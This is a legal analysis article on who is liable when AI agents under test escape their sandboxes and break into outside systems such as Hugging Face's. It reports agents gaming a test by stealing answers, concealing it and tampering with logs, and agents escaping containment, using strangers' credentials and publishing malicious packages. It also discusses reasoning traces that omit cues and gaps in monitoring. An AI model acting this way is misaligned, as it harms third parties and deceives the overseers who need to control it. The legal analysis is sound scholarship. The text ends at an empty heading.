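The main argument against letting a program take the employee's place is that corporate punishment is easier to defend when an employee is guilty. *Hilton Hotels* may have been unfair to the hotel's managers, but at least one person had knowingly done wrong. If that person were replaced by a program, a court could convict a company when nobody in it had done anything blameworthy. Some people would accept that result, but they should defend it openly as liability without fault.

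The substitution is easier to defend in tort, where the result is compensation rather than punishment. It would also help claimants more there, because some torts do not require knowledge of wrongdoing. A person who takes someone else's coat, mistaking it for their own, can be liable for interfering with the owner's property. So if Mythos 5 were an employee, its belief that everything was simulated would not necessarily protect Anthropic. The victims would still have to prove the right kind of damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court required some harm to the computer system or its functioning, and copying data may not cause any.

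A legislature could make developers answer for their agents' acts even though the agents lack legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang point to Roman law, which denied enslaved people legal personality but let creditors sue slaveholders over business that enslaved people conducted. The slaveholder was fully liable for transactions he had ordered. For other transactions, creditors could recover only up to the value of the *peculium*, a fund that the enslaved person managed. A modern statute could similarly impose liability with or without a cap, while leaving the agents as property.

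Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the nonprofit LASST is suing OpenAI for a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI "and its AI agents" from entering other people's systems without permission. Judges routinely extend such orders to a company's employees and human agents, and can punish those who knowingly disobey. They can't punish software, so mentioning the AI agents would mainly make clear that OpenAI has to control them.

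### Whether stealing test answers is part of the job

If a court or legislature accepted the comparison with employees, developers would probably argue next that their agents had gone on a frolic. The behavior of OpenAI's agents gives this argument some support. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that those involved found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days hiding it, trying to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. According to Liu, Painter called the Hugging Face attack "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious goal.

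OpenAI could argue that cheating defeated the purpose of the work, which was to measure how well its models could exploit software. Results from a model that stole the answers don't reliably measure that. Likewise, an employee who steals the answers to an exam set by their employer is hardly doing the employer's business.

But the Restatement's test concerns the employee's purpose, and the agents had been told to solve the exercises. Stealing solutions was a dishonest way to do that. A salesman who forges orders to meet a target also gives his employer false information, but he is clearly still trying to do his job. Concealment does not change this, because employees who break the law for their company usually hide it. California's test may be even less favourable to OpenAI, which would struggle to call the break-ins startling when it had assigned the agents to break into software.

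In the English case *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor with a grudge against the supermarket chain put the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business. The case of OpenAI's agents differs in that nobody has suggested they had a grudge against OpenAI or Hugging Face.

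Wu's article concerns hacking law and agents that act for customers, but it offers another way to think about scope, which is to ask whom the agent was acting for. An agent that carries out a user's task should normally count as an extension of the user, unless the company behind the agent has begun to use the access for its own ends. In a developer's own test, the developer is both the user and the company, so if the agent was acting for anyone, it was acting for the developer.

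Anthropic has come close to conceding that Claude was acting within the scope of its work. It said in its July report that the exercises told Claude to break into another machine, so attacking one was "in line with the task Claude had been given", and that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote this to show that the failures were mostly operational, but a claimant's lawyer could use the same words to support a vicarious liability claim. OpenAI has the opposite problem, because emphasising that its agents departed from their task strengthens its frolic argument but makes its models sound more alarming.

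Even in the strangest episode, every step Mythos 5 took was meant to capture the flag. To publish its malicious package, it needed an account with the registry, which required an email address. It first thought it needed a phone number to get one, tried and failed to get money to pay for the number, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require it. Anthropic commented that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. That is relevant to what an employee in the model's position would have known, but it doesn't change the purpose of the steps.

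The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medicine spending. Breaking in was further from that assignment than it would have been from a hacking test, but the agent was still looking for information about its topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 was even closer to its instructions in Philadelphia, because the exercise required it to invent and perform tasks on web pages. If the agents were legally employees, claimants would therefore have fairly little trouble showing that they acted within the scope of employment in most of these cases.

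### Proposals to fill the gap

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law to analyse AI agents. Lawyers and economists have long studied the problems that arise when an agent acts for a principal but knows more than the principal, has discretion, and may be disloyal. Kolt finds the same problems in AI agents, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on systems that act quickly, at great scale and for reasons people cannot easily interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and to assign liability for them.

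This explains well why the developers lost track of their agents. It helps Hugging Face less, because most of agency law protects principals from their agents. The duty of loyalty, for example, would let OpenAI complain that its agents had cheated on its test. A third party injured by an agent has to rely on vicarious liability, which again raises the question of whether software can commit a wrong.

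*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws for their principals, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It also suggests that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights. If an agent with such duties hacked a company, the agent itself would have broken the law, and a legislature could make its principal liable for that breach through a form of respondeat superior.

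However, an agent can only follow the law as it applies to the facts it believes. Mythos 5 already recognised that a real attack would be wrong but did not believe that this one was real, so more legal training might not have stopped it. Opus 4.7 is a better case for the proposal, since it carried on after recognising that its target was real. Both models had already been through their normal safety training. A duty on the agent would not by itself compensate anyone, so a statute would still have to specify who pays when the agent breaches that duty.

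Mukherjee and Chang would keep all the duties on humans and use the agent as evidence about those humans. Their framework treats the goal an AI system was built to pursue as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for reasonable care. A court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, and weigh how much each contributed to the harm. If the harm was unforeseeable and no flaw in the safety architecture enabled it, nobody would be liable.

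For the Hugging Face attack, the court would look at the instruction to exploit software, what OpenAI could have learned from its agents' logs, and the sandbox with its link to the outside. This method suits a claim that OpenAI was careless, but it would do little for a hacking prosecution. Mukherjee and Chang think it extends to criminal law, although none of their five case studies is a criminal prosecution. Where an AI system's logs or internal risk assessments show a danger, they would treat the developer as having constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known. The CFAA requires intentional access, and showing that a company should have known of a danger does not prove intent. The system's goal is not much better as a proxy for intent, since OpenAI's stated goal was to solve a lawful test.

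The bill announced by Senators Hawley and Murphy would avoid these fictions by punishing developers and operators for their own failures. According to 葉, it would also let state attorneys general prosecute them. This is notable because federal prosecutors normally enforce federal criminal law, and the states have so far pursued OpenAI more actively than the Justice Department has.

### Anthropic and its contractor

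Anthropic's tests involved two companies, so the ordinary law on human contractors also matters. A business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. If a shop hires an electrician who carelessly starts a fire next door, the neighbour's claim is against the electrician. This is because a contractor runs its own business and decides how to do the job, whereas an employer can direct how an employee works.

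Irregular looks like an independent contractor. It supplied environments that Anthropic had not built, and it chose the fictional company name that turned out to match a real website. If the open connection was Irregular's mistake, Anthropic would not be liable for it under the general rule, but American courts recognise several exceptions.

| When the hiring company may be liable | How it applies to Anthropic |
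|---|---|
| It was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the contractor | The most promising argument, because the companies misunderstood each other about internet access |
| It kept control over part of the work | Plausible, because Anthropic supplied the model and wrote the prompt |
| The work was especially dangerous | Arguable, but courts developed this exception mainly for physical harm |
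| The law gave it a duty that it could not delegate | Weak, because no court or statute appears to have made securing an AI test such a duty |

The first exception makes the hiring company liable for its own fault. Anthropic has acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has also said that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible for an engineering team but is not an admission that Irregular has no share of the liability.

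The contractor rule may also be irrelevant, because Claude, not Irregular, entered the victims' systems. If software is an instrument of the person who uses it, Claude was Anthropic's instrument, and Irregular provided the environment in which Anthropic used it. Anthropic then could not blame Irregular for everything Claude did, even if Irregular failed to close off that environment.

Comparing the agent to an employee leads to a similar result. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts often ask which firm had the right to control the work that caused the harm. Anthropic had trained Claude, told it what to do and could shut it down. As far as the public account shows, Irregular controlled only the test environment. A victim would therefore be wise to sue each company for its own negligence. The companies can agree between themselves who will bear the cost, but that agreement does not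 bind a victim who never signed it.

### When the evaluator is a government

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so a claim over its test would be a claim against the Crown. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for torts committed by its "servants or agents", much as if it were a private employer. A proviso limits this to acts for which the servant or agent would also have been personally liable. Even if "agents" included AI agents, the proviso would exclude Claude Mythos 5's acts, because no court could hold it liable. To make the Crown liable, the claimant would have to find an official who committed a tort, for example by carelessly leaving the agent unsupervised.

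English law could otherwise interpret the scope of employment fairly broadly. The officials who gave the agent internet access were doing their jobs, and the government could rely on *Morrisons* only if they had been pursuing a private aim. The officials also remain personally subject to the criminal law, even if the institute is immune.

An American victim would probably have to sue in England. US law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits. An exception for torts covers some injuries and property damage in the United States, but it excludes claims arising from deceit, and much of what the institute's agent did was deceit. Courts have also read the exception narrowly for acts done through computers. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American citizen in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case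 because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. The institute would have the same defence if its staff ran the test from Britain.

The US government would have comparable protection if a federal agency ran such a test. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over the wrongs of federal employees acting within the scope of their employment. It excludes the wrongs of independent contractors, claims arising from deceit, and decisions that involve policy judgment. Giving an agent internet access might well be a policy judgment, but failing to read its logs probably would not be.

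These rules give a developer a reason not to offer its models for government testing, because people harmed by a test may find it easier to sue the developer than the government, even if the government made the mistake. Vicarious liability should not help them, because the institute was not Anthropic's employee or under its control. They would need to show that Anthropic itself did something wrong, such as failing to warn the institute of a danger Anthropic knew about.

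### Why English companies answer for fewer crimes

Ohm's substitution would have much less effect in an English criminal court, because an ordinary employee's guilt does not usually make the company guilty. In the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the special packs and charged a customer the full price. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken proper precautions. The House of Lords held that the manager counted as another person because he was not part of the company's "directing mind and will", which normally meant the directors and others at the very top.

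In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some other countries, took a more flexible approach. Two investment managers had secretly used their company's authority to buy a large stake in a New Zealand business, and the company had not made the disclosure the law required. Lord Hoffmann interpreted the statute as treating the responsible manager's knowledge as the company's, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by keeping its board uninformed. A prosecutor could try the same argument with the Computer Misuse Act, but it is weaker there because the Act is a general criminal law, not a set of duties for companies.

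The older rule suits large companies badly, since their directors rarely do the work themselves. In 2018 judges rejected fraud charges against Barclays over a fundraising during the financial crisis, because even its chief executive and finance director lacked full authority over the deal and so did not count as the bank's directing mind.

Parliament responded with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since December 2023, an organisation has been guilty of a listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. The head of a developer's testing programme might qualify, but the engineer who set up the network would not.

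The listed crimes include fraud and bribery, but not the offences in the Computer Misuse Act. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, was drafted to extend the rule to every criminal offence. The extension could not apply to acts committed before it came into force, so a prosecutor would have to check the date of the test. Even the wider rule applies only if a senior manager personally committed the offence. Claude is not a senior manager, and a head of testing at a company like Anthropic who thought the sandbox was closed would not have committed an offence.

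## Whether a company knows what its staff and its models know

In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, several groups of OpenAI employees each saw part of what the company's agents were doing. Even if none of them saw enough to be guilty of anything, a prosecutor might try to combine what they knew and treat it as OpenAI's knowledge, a theory lawyers call collective knowledge.

### The Bank of New England

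American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. James McDonough withdrew more than that from the Bank of New England 31 times in 1983 and 1984. Each time, he handed one teller several cheques for less than $10,000 each and received all the cash at once. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted it of wilfully failing to report them, which required proof that the bank knew about its duty and intended to disobey the law.

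In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the bank's conviction. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. On appeal, Judge Hugh Bownes called the instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide up both work and knowledge.

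This part of the instruction covered only knowledge. The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully only if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge told jurors to consider whether the bank had taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it and responded to the information it received.

There was evidence of both a deliberate choice not to report and indifference to the duty to report. A teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees speculated that he was a bookmaker, but nobody asked whether the bank should report him. Murphy, another head teller and McDonough were all acquitted, so the jury may have convicted the bank for its indifference rather than for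 Murphy's choice.

The case supports collective knowledge less strongly than its fame suggests. If the teller told the truth, Murphy knew about both the withdrawals and the rule, so the jury hardly needed to combine what different employees knew.

### Adding up facts and adding up minds

Suppose one employee of a haulage firm knows that a lorry's brakes are worn, and another knows that the lorry is leaving tonight. It is reasonable to say that the firm knows both facts, but much less reasonable to say that it decided to send out a dangerous lorry, because nobody there made that decision. *Bank of New England* supports combining what different employees know, but it does not establish that a company can have a guilty mind when none of its employees has one.

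The most important later case involved Science Applications International (SAIC), a contractor that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials. SAIC had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but it also worked with companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil anti-fraud law, and had to prove that SAIC acted "knowingly". The trial judge told jurors to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". The jury found for the government, and the fraud judgment was about $6.5 million.

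The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that judgment aside in *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010). Under the jury instruction, jurors could have found that the company acted knowingly even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court thought this would punish "negligence or mistake by another name". It had already said in *Saba v. Air France* (1996) that several employees' negligent acts do not combine into a wrongful corporate intent.

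The D.C. Circuit distinguished *Bank of New England* for two reasons. The more persuasive one is that the False Claims Act already covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so if a company's structure kept it from learning the truth, a claimant can try to prove that the structure itself was reckless. The court also said that the wrongful intent in *Bank of New England* had come from specific employees, which is only partly right, because the jury could also convict the bank for flagrant indifference.

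A prosecutor in a hacking case could reply that the CFAA's main offences contain no such provision, so courts need the collective knowledge doctrine to stop companies from avoiding liability by splitting knowledge between departments. But those offences require intent, and even Bownes did not treat pooled knowledge as enough to prove intent. Neither decision binds courts in California.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

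On 31 July, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that the company had apparently failed to detect its agents' activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). OpenAI's August technical report shows that employees had noticed related activity at least three times before the attack.

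| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert | Traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the Artifactory server and took it offline |
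| 5 and 6 July | OpenAI staff | Repaired the server, withdrew shared credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI staff | Resumed hacking tests |

The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner based on some of the early signals.

It also says that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communications "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. This does not cover leaders in other parts of the company, such as those who ran the tests or the research. It also means that what the responders learned on 27 June had not reached their own leaders more than a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal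 documents, and that Alabama's has subpoenaed the company. Those documents may show how far up the company the information travelled.

### What the total would prove

Collective knowledge would help a prosecutor most with the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Suppose the person who approved it knew about the compromised server but not about the message board or the internet access in May. That person would have known of one problem, which colleagues had apparently fixed. OpenAI as a whole knew that its agents had gone online without permission, that they were cooperating through a channel nobody had given them, and that someone had taken over the server between them and the internet. Restarting the tests within two days looks much more reckless for a company that knew all this than for the person who approved it.

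Adding up what OpenAI's employees knew still leaves out some important facts. Nobody there knew about the separate flaw that let agents get out in July, and apparently nobody expected the agents to attack Hugging Face.

On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the attack that Hugging Face disclosed in July. It is unclear whether the team that noticed the disallowed internet access also saw the May incident. If it did, OpenAI's combined knowledge would include the fact that its agents had already used strangers' credentials on the same platform.

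Even then, the prosecutor would have no proof of intent. OpenAI's knowledge that agents escaped in May does not show that it wanted them to escape in July, and repairing the server is good evidence that it wanted to keep them in. A CFAA charge would fail for the same reason as before.

Recklessness is a closer question. If some employees saw the warning signs and others, unaware of them, restarted the tests, no individual was reckless. To call OpenAI reckless, a court would have to combine one group's awareness with another group's decision, which the D.C. Circuit refused to allow. In states that follow the Model Penal Code, the knowledge of junior staff would matter even less, because someone senior usually has to be at fault.

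A better argument would be that OpenAI's failure to pass on the information was itself flagrant indifference. The instruction in the bank's case lists what a prosecutor could look for, and the evidence on those points is mixed. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts its monitoring tool raised. But the company had no settled procedure for escalating misbehaviour by models, though it has since begun to write one. It monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but mostly did not monitor the reasoning of models under test.

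OpenAI's later conduct would probably help it. Bownes allowed the jury to consider the bank's behaviour after the charged period, when it knew that investigators were interested in McDonough and still waited months to file. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests shortly after investigating the 19 July alert, and had halted all work with the research model by 25 July. On the public chronology alone, its communications look negligent but not flagrantly indifferent.

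### Warnings to executives

A prosecutor would not need to rely on collective knowledge if one senior person had been told enough. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the article's opening paragraphs, which Marcus reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

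If this is accurate, it is the most damaging evidence yet of recklessness, because it concerns identifiable people at the top of the company. Their reported reason, keeping to a release date, is commercial, which also weakens OpenAI's argument that the tests served public safety. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, predicts that the headline will be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit, but the emails would be far more useful to a claimant.

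The emails may still be weaker evidence than they seem. Executives could have received a complaint about poor monitoring yet believed that agents could not get through the sandbox. OpenAI might also argue that the emails concerned other models, because it never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking. The newspaper's account of what followed relies on two unnamed employees, and OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

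Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and the names of those who approved it. They point out that such a record can be an effective defence against an accusation of recklessness. It would also make collective knowledge largely unnecessary, because it would show what particular people knew at the time. If those people had known about the message board and restarted the tests anyway, prosecutors could convict them more easily with the record than with any theory about the company as a whole.

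### Whether a model's reasoning is company knowledge

Anthropic's staff did not know that its test environments were online, but in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company. If that recognition counted as Anthropic's knowledge, the company would have known about a break-in while it was happening.

The argument for treating a model's knowledge as the company's starts from an ordinary rule of agency law. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal normally has notice of what its agent knows if the information is material to the agent's duties, even if the agent never passes it on. Someone who sends an agent to inspect a house cannot claim ignorance of a leaking roof that the agent saw. Without this rule, people could avoid notice of inconvenient facts by acting through others and telling them not to report back.

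The same worry applies to software. If a bank replaced Murphy with a program that recognised reportable withdrawals but ignored them, the bank would legally know less than when it employed her, even though it could read everything the program had written. Anthropic could likewise have read Claude's reasoning at any time. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its monitors.

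Treating an AI agent's reasoning as its company's knowledge can have odd results. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Under this approach, OpenAI would already have known that it was the attacker. But the law could reach the same conclusion if human employees had carried out the attack without telling their managers, so the oddity is not a decisive objection.

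The main legal objection, as with vicarious liability, is that an agent has to be a person. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, takes a similar view. He thinks an AI system can act but has no state of mind. He discusses a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system's conduct as that of the company that controls and benefits from it. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which avoids asking what the software knows. Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern.

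The closest judicial decision is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The dispute depended on whether one side knew that the other was making a mistake, and the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known rather than at the program. However, those programs followed fixed rules and produced no written account of what they were doing.

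Even if the law changed, a model's reasoning would be an unreliable guide to what a company knows. After Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way out of its correct suspicion, it mistook the automated scanners that installed its malicious package for scripted characters in the exercise. It is hard to say whether Anthropic would then have known the truth or been honestly mistaken. In two of the four Opus runs, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, so Anthropic would apparently have held different beliefs about the same company in different runs.

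Most troublingly, a court might combine a model's reasoning with what the staff knew. Anthropic's staff knew that they had no permission to attack outside companies but did not know that Claude was attacking one. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real. Together, these two pieces of information amount to knowledge of an unauthorised break-in, though no person had that knowledge. The D.C. Circuit's objection to pooling scattered information is stronger here than it was in SAIC's case, because half of the information would come from a model, which cannot be guilty.

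The objections to imputing knowledge to a company are stronger in criminal cases, because a conviction should rest on what some person understood or on a fault in the organisation that a court can describe. The argument for imputation is better in civil cases where a company need only have had reason to know something, because it is fair to hold a business responsible for reading its own records when it has cause to.

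### Reasoning traces as evidence

A trace can help a court establish what an agent did, in what order and in response to which instruction, even if the trace does not count as anyone's knowledge.

American rules of evidence are fairly favourable to records such as an AI agent's reasoning trace. The hearsay rule restricts statements made by people, and in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) the Ninth Circuit held that a location marker generated automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay. A reasoning trace is much less mechanical than a map marker, but no person made the statements in it. The party relying on the trace would still have to show that it was genuine, and the other side could dispute how much it proved.

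A model's reasoning trace can leave out information the model used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to test questions and checked whether their reasoning mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only about a quarter of the time. A trace in which Opus 4.7 recognises a real company is therefore decent evidence that the information was available to the model, but a trace without such a passage doesn't prove that it was unavailable.

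Traces can also show what people would have learned if they had looked. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that the warning signs were detectable, which supports an accusation of carelessness, but it does not prove that anyone knew, because the system was not running on those tests at the time.

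Once a person reads a trace, the difficult theories become unnecessary. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a future case, the records might show exactly when an employee learned that an agent was inside someone else's system. If that employee let it continue, a prosecutor could rely on what a human being knew and chose to do. (Whether this gives companies a reason to monitor less is a separate question.)

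### Australia's test of corporate culture

Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to find a company at fault without combining the knowledge held across the company. Under section 12.3, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" with the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices, either across the company or in the part where the offence took place.

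OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, about three weeks after a team noticed other agents going online without permission. A prosecutor could use the emails to executives as evidence of a culture that put speed before control. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A long history of such complaints is stronger evidence of a company's culture than one bad decision.

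But the culture has to concern compliance with the particular law. A company can be careless about its own security without tolerating unlawful access to other people's data. The Code also attributes the physical part of an offence to a company through its employees, agents and officers, so the prosecution would probably have to show that employees caused the access by setting the AI agent to work. Australian prosecutors have rarely used the culture provision, and using it here would be ambitious.

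Section 12.4 of the Code fits OpenAI's July chronology better. It allows a court to find a company negligent by looking at its employees' conduct as a whole, even if no individual was negligent. Evidence of negligence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for conveying relevant information to the people who need it, which is close to what happened between 27 June and 7 July. However, section 12.4 applies only to offences of negligence, and Australia's offence of unauthorised access requires intent and knowledge. Australian law therefore permits the kind of aggregation that the D.C. Circuit rejected, but not for unauthorised access.

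### Failing to prevent an offence

English courts have refused to add up individual employees' faults to establish a company's guilt. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had dismissed the idea. The High Court rejected the argument that several people's failings could together make the operator guilty of manslaughter, and the prosecution collapsed in 1990. Parliament later created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which concerns how a company organises its activities but applies only when someone dies.

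For some economic crimes, Parliament has made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent the crime. The first of these offences covered bribery, and later ones cover tax evasion and fraud. As Slabe explains, a large organisation is guilty of the fraud offence if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it. The prosecution does not have to prove what the organisation knew, but the organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

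The UK offences would not have applied to the tests, because they require a person to commit the underlying crime and do not cover hacking. Slabe therefore proposes a new offence for AI. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions.

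In a case against OpenAI, this would make the warnings from May to July evidence about precautions. The company could not defend itself by showing that the responders had not told their leaders, because a reasonable procedure would have ensured they did. Anthropic would have to prove that it was reasonable to rely on its contractor's sandbox without checking the connection, which would be difficult after admitting that careful checks would have helped. Slabe describes the offence as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed.

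American law already has something similar for banks. Slabe points to the crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The crime comes from the same body of law as the reporting duty that the Bank of New England broke. A prosecutor can now charge a bank directly with running a bad compliance system, but must still prove some fault because the failure has to be wilful.

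Slabe's proposal needs some changes. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Anthropic had developed the model and the institute was using it. If a defendant must have both developed and deployed the system, the offence would cover neither Anthropic nor the institute. The harm threshold could also exclude most of the disclosed incidents. One of them, for example, led only to a false tip in a spam folder.

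## Negligence claims by those who were harmed

A company that finds someone else's AI agent in its systems can sue for negligence without proving that anyone intended or foresaw the break-in. It has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage the law compensates. Ryan Calo expects most victims to need a negligence claim. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI companies liable without fault under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

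Hugging Face could probably prove duty, breach and causation against OpenAI. It would have more trouble with damage, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

### Duty and foreseeability

The judge decides whether a duty of care exists. Under the general rule in section 1714 of California's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property. An AI agent is property, so this rule seems to cover a developer that runs one carelessly.

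Developers will probably reply that nobody could have foreseen what their agents did. The strength of that reply depends on how much detail they had to foresee. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. But in *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of hot liquid, and an unforeseeable chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because, although a splash from the lid was foreseeable, it considered an eruption a different kind of accident.

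OpenAI could describe its accident as narrowly as the court did in *Doughty*, saying that hundreds of agents cooperated, found an unknown flaw in a package server and broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. Hugging Face would describe it more broadly, saying that agents told to exploit software got out and exploited someone else's software.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article for the *Journal of Tort Law*, examines foreseeability in negligence claims over AI agents. American juries consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant breached a duty of care and whether the harm was too remote from the carelessness. In most states, judges also consider it earlier, when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty at all, and most of them look at the particular claimant's injury or risk. A developer may therefore win before a jury hears the case if the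 accident was strange enough. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, and a handful of other states consider only the general category of risk.

Abungu wants more courts to use general categories when judging foreseeability. These courts would accept that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, and would leave the details of the accident to the jury. Abungu mainly argues that developers are responsible for the unpredictability of their models because they could have used simpler methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, but chose methods that perform better and are harder to explain. Abungu considers the objection that unpredictability is intrinsic to such complex systems, and replies that developers could still reduce it by designing for more than performance.

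The reply is only partly convincing. A decision tree cannot do what Claude does, so the choice was whether to build such a model at all, and a court that found it careless to build one would come close to imposing liability without fault. Claimants in the testing cases have a simpler argument. An evaluator that orders an agent to break into a computer can foresee that the agent might break into the wrong one, even if nobody understands how the model works.

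California courts already do roughly what Abungu recommends. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a motorist died after hitting a lorry whose driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack. The California Supreme Court held that judges should ask whether a general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred. Abungu's proposal would therefore matter more in other states. It also covers only personal injury and expressly excludes economic loss, the only loss most victims of these tests appear to have suffered.

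Some claimants could have trouble showing that they were foreseeable victims. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's parcel, which turned out to contain fireworks, and the explosion injured Mrs Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Claude Mythos 5 had no information about the security company whose scanner ran its malicious package. But a malicious package in a public registry endangers anyone who installs it, so the company was a much more predictable victim than Mrs Palsgraf.

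### Breach and the developers' admissions

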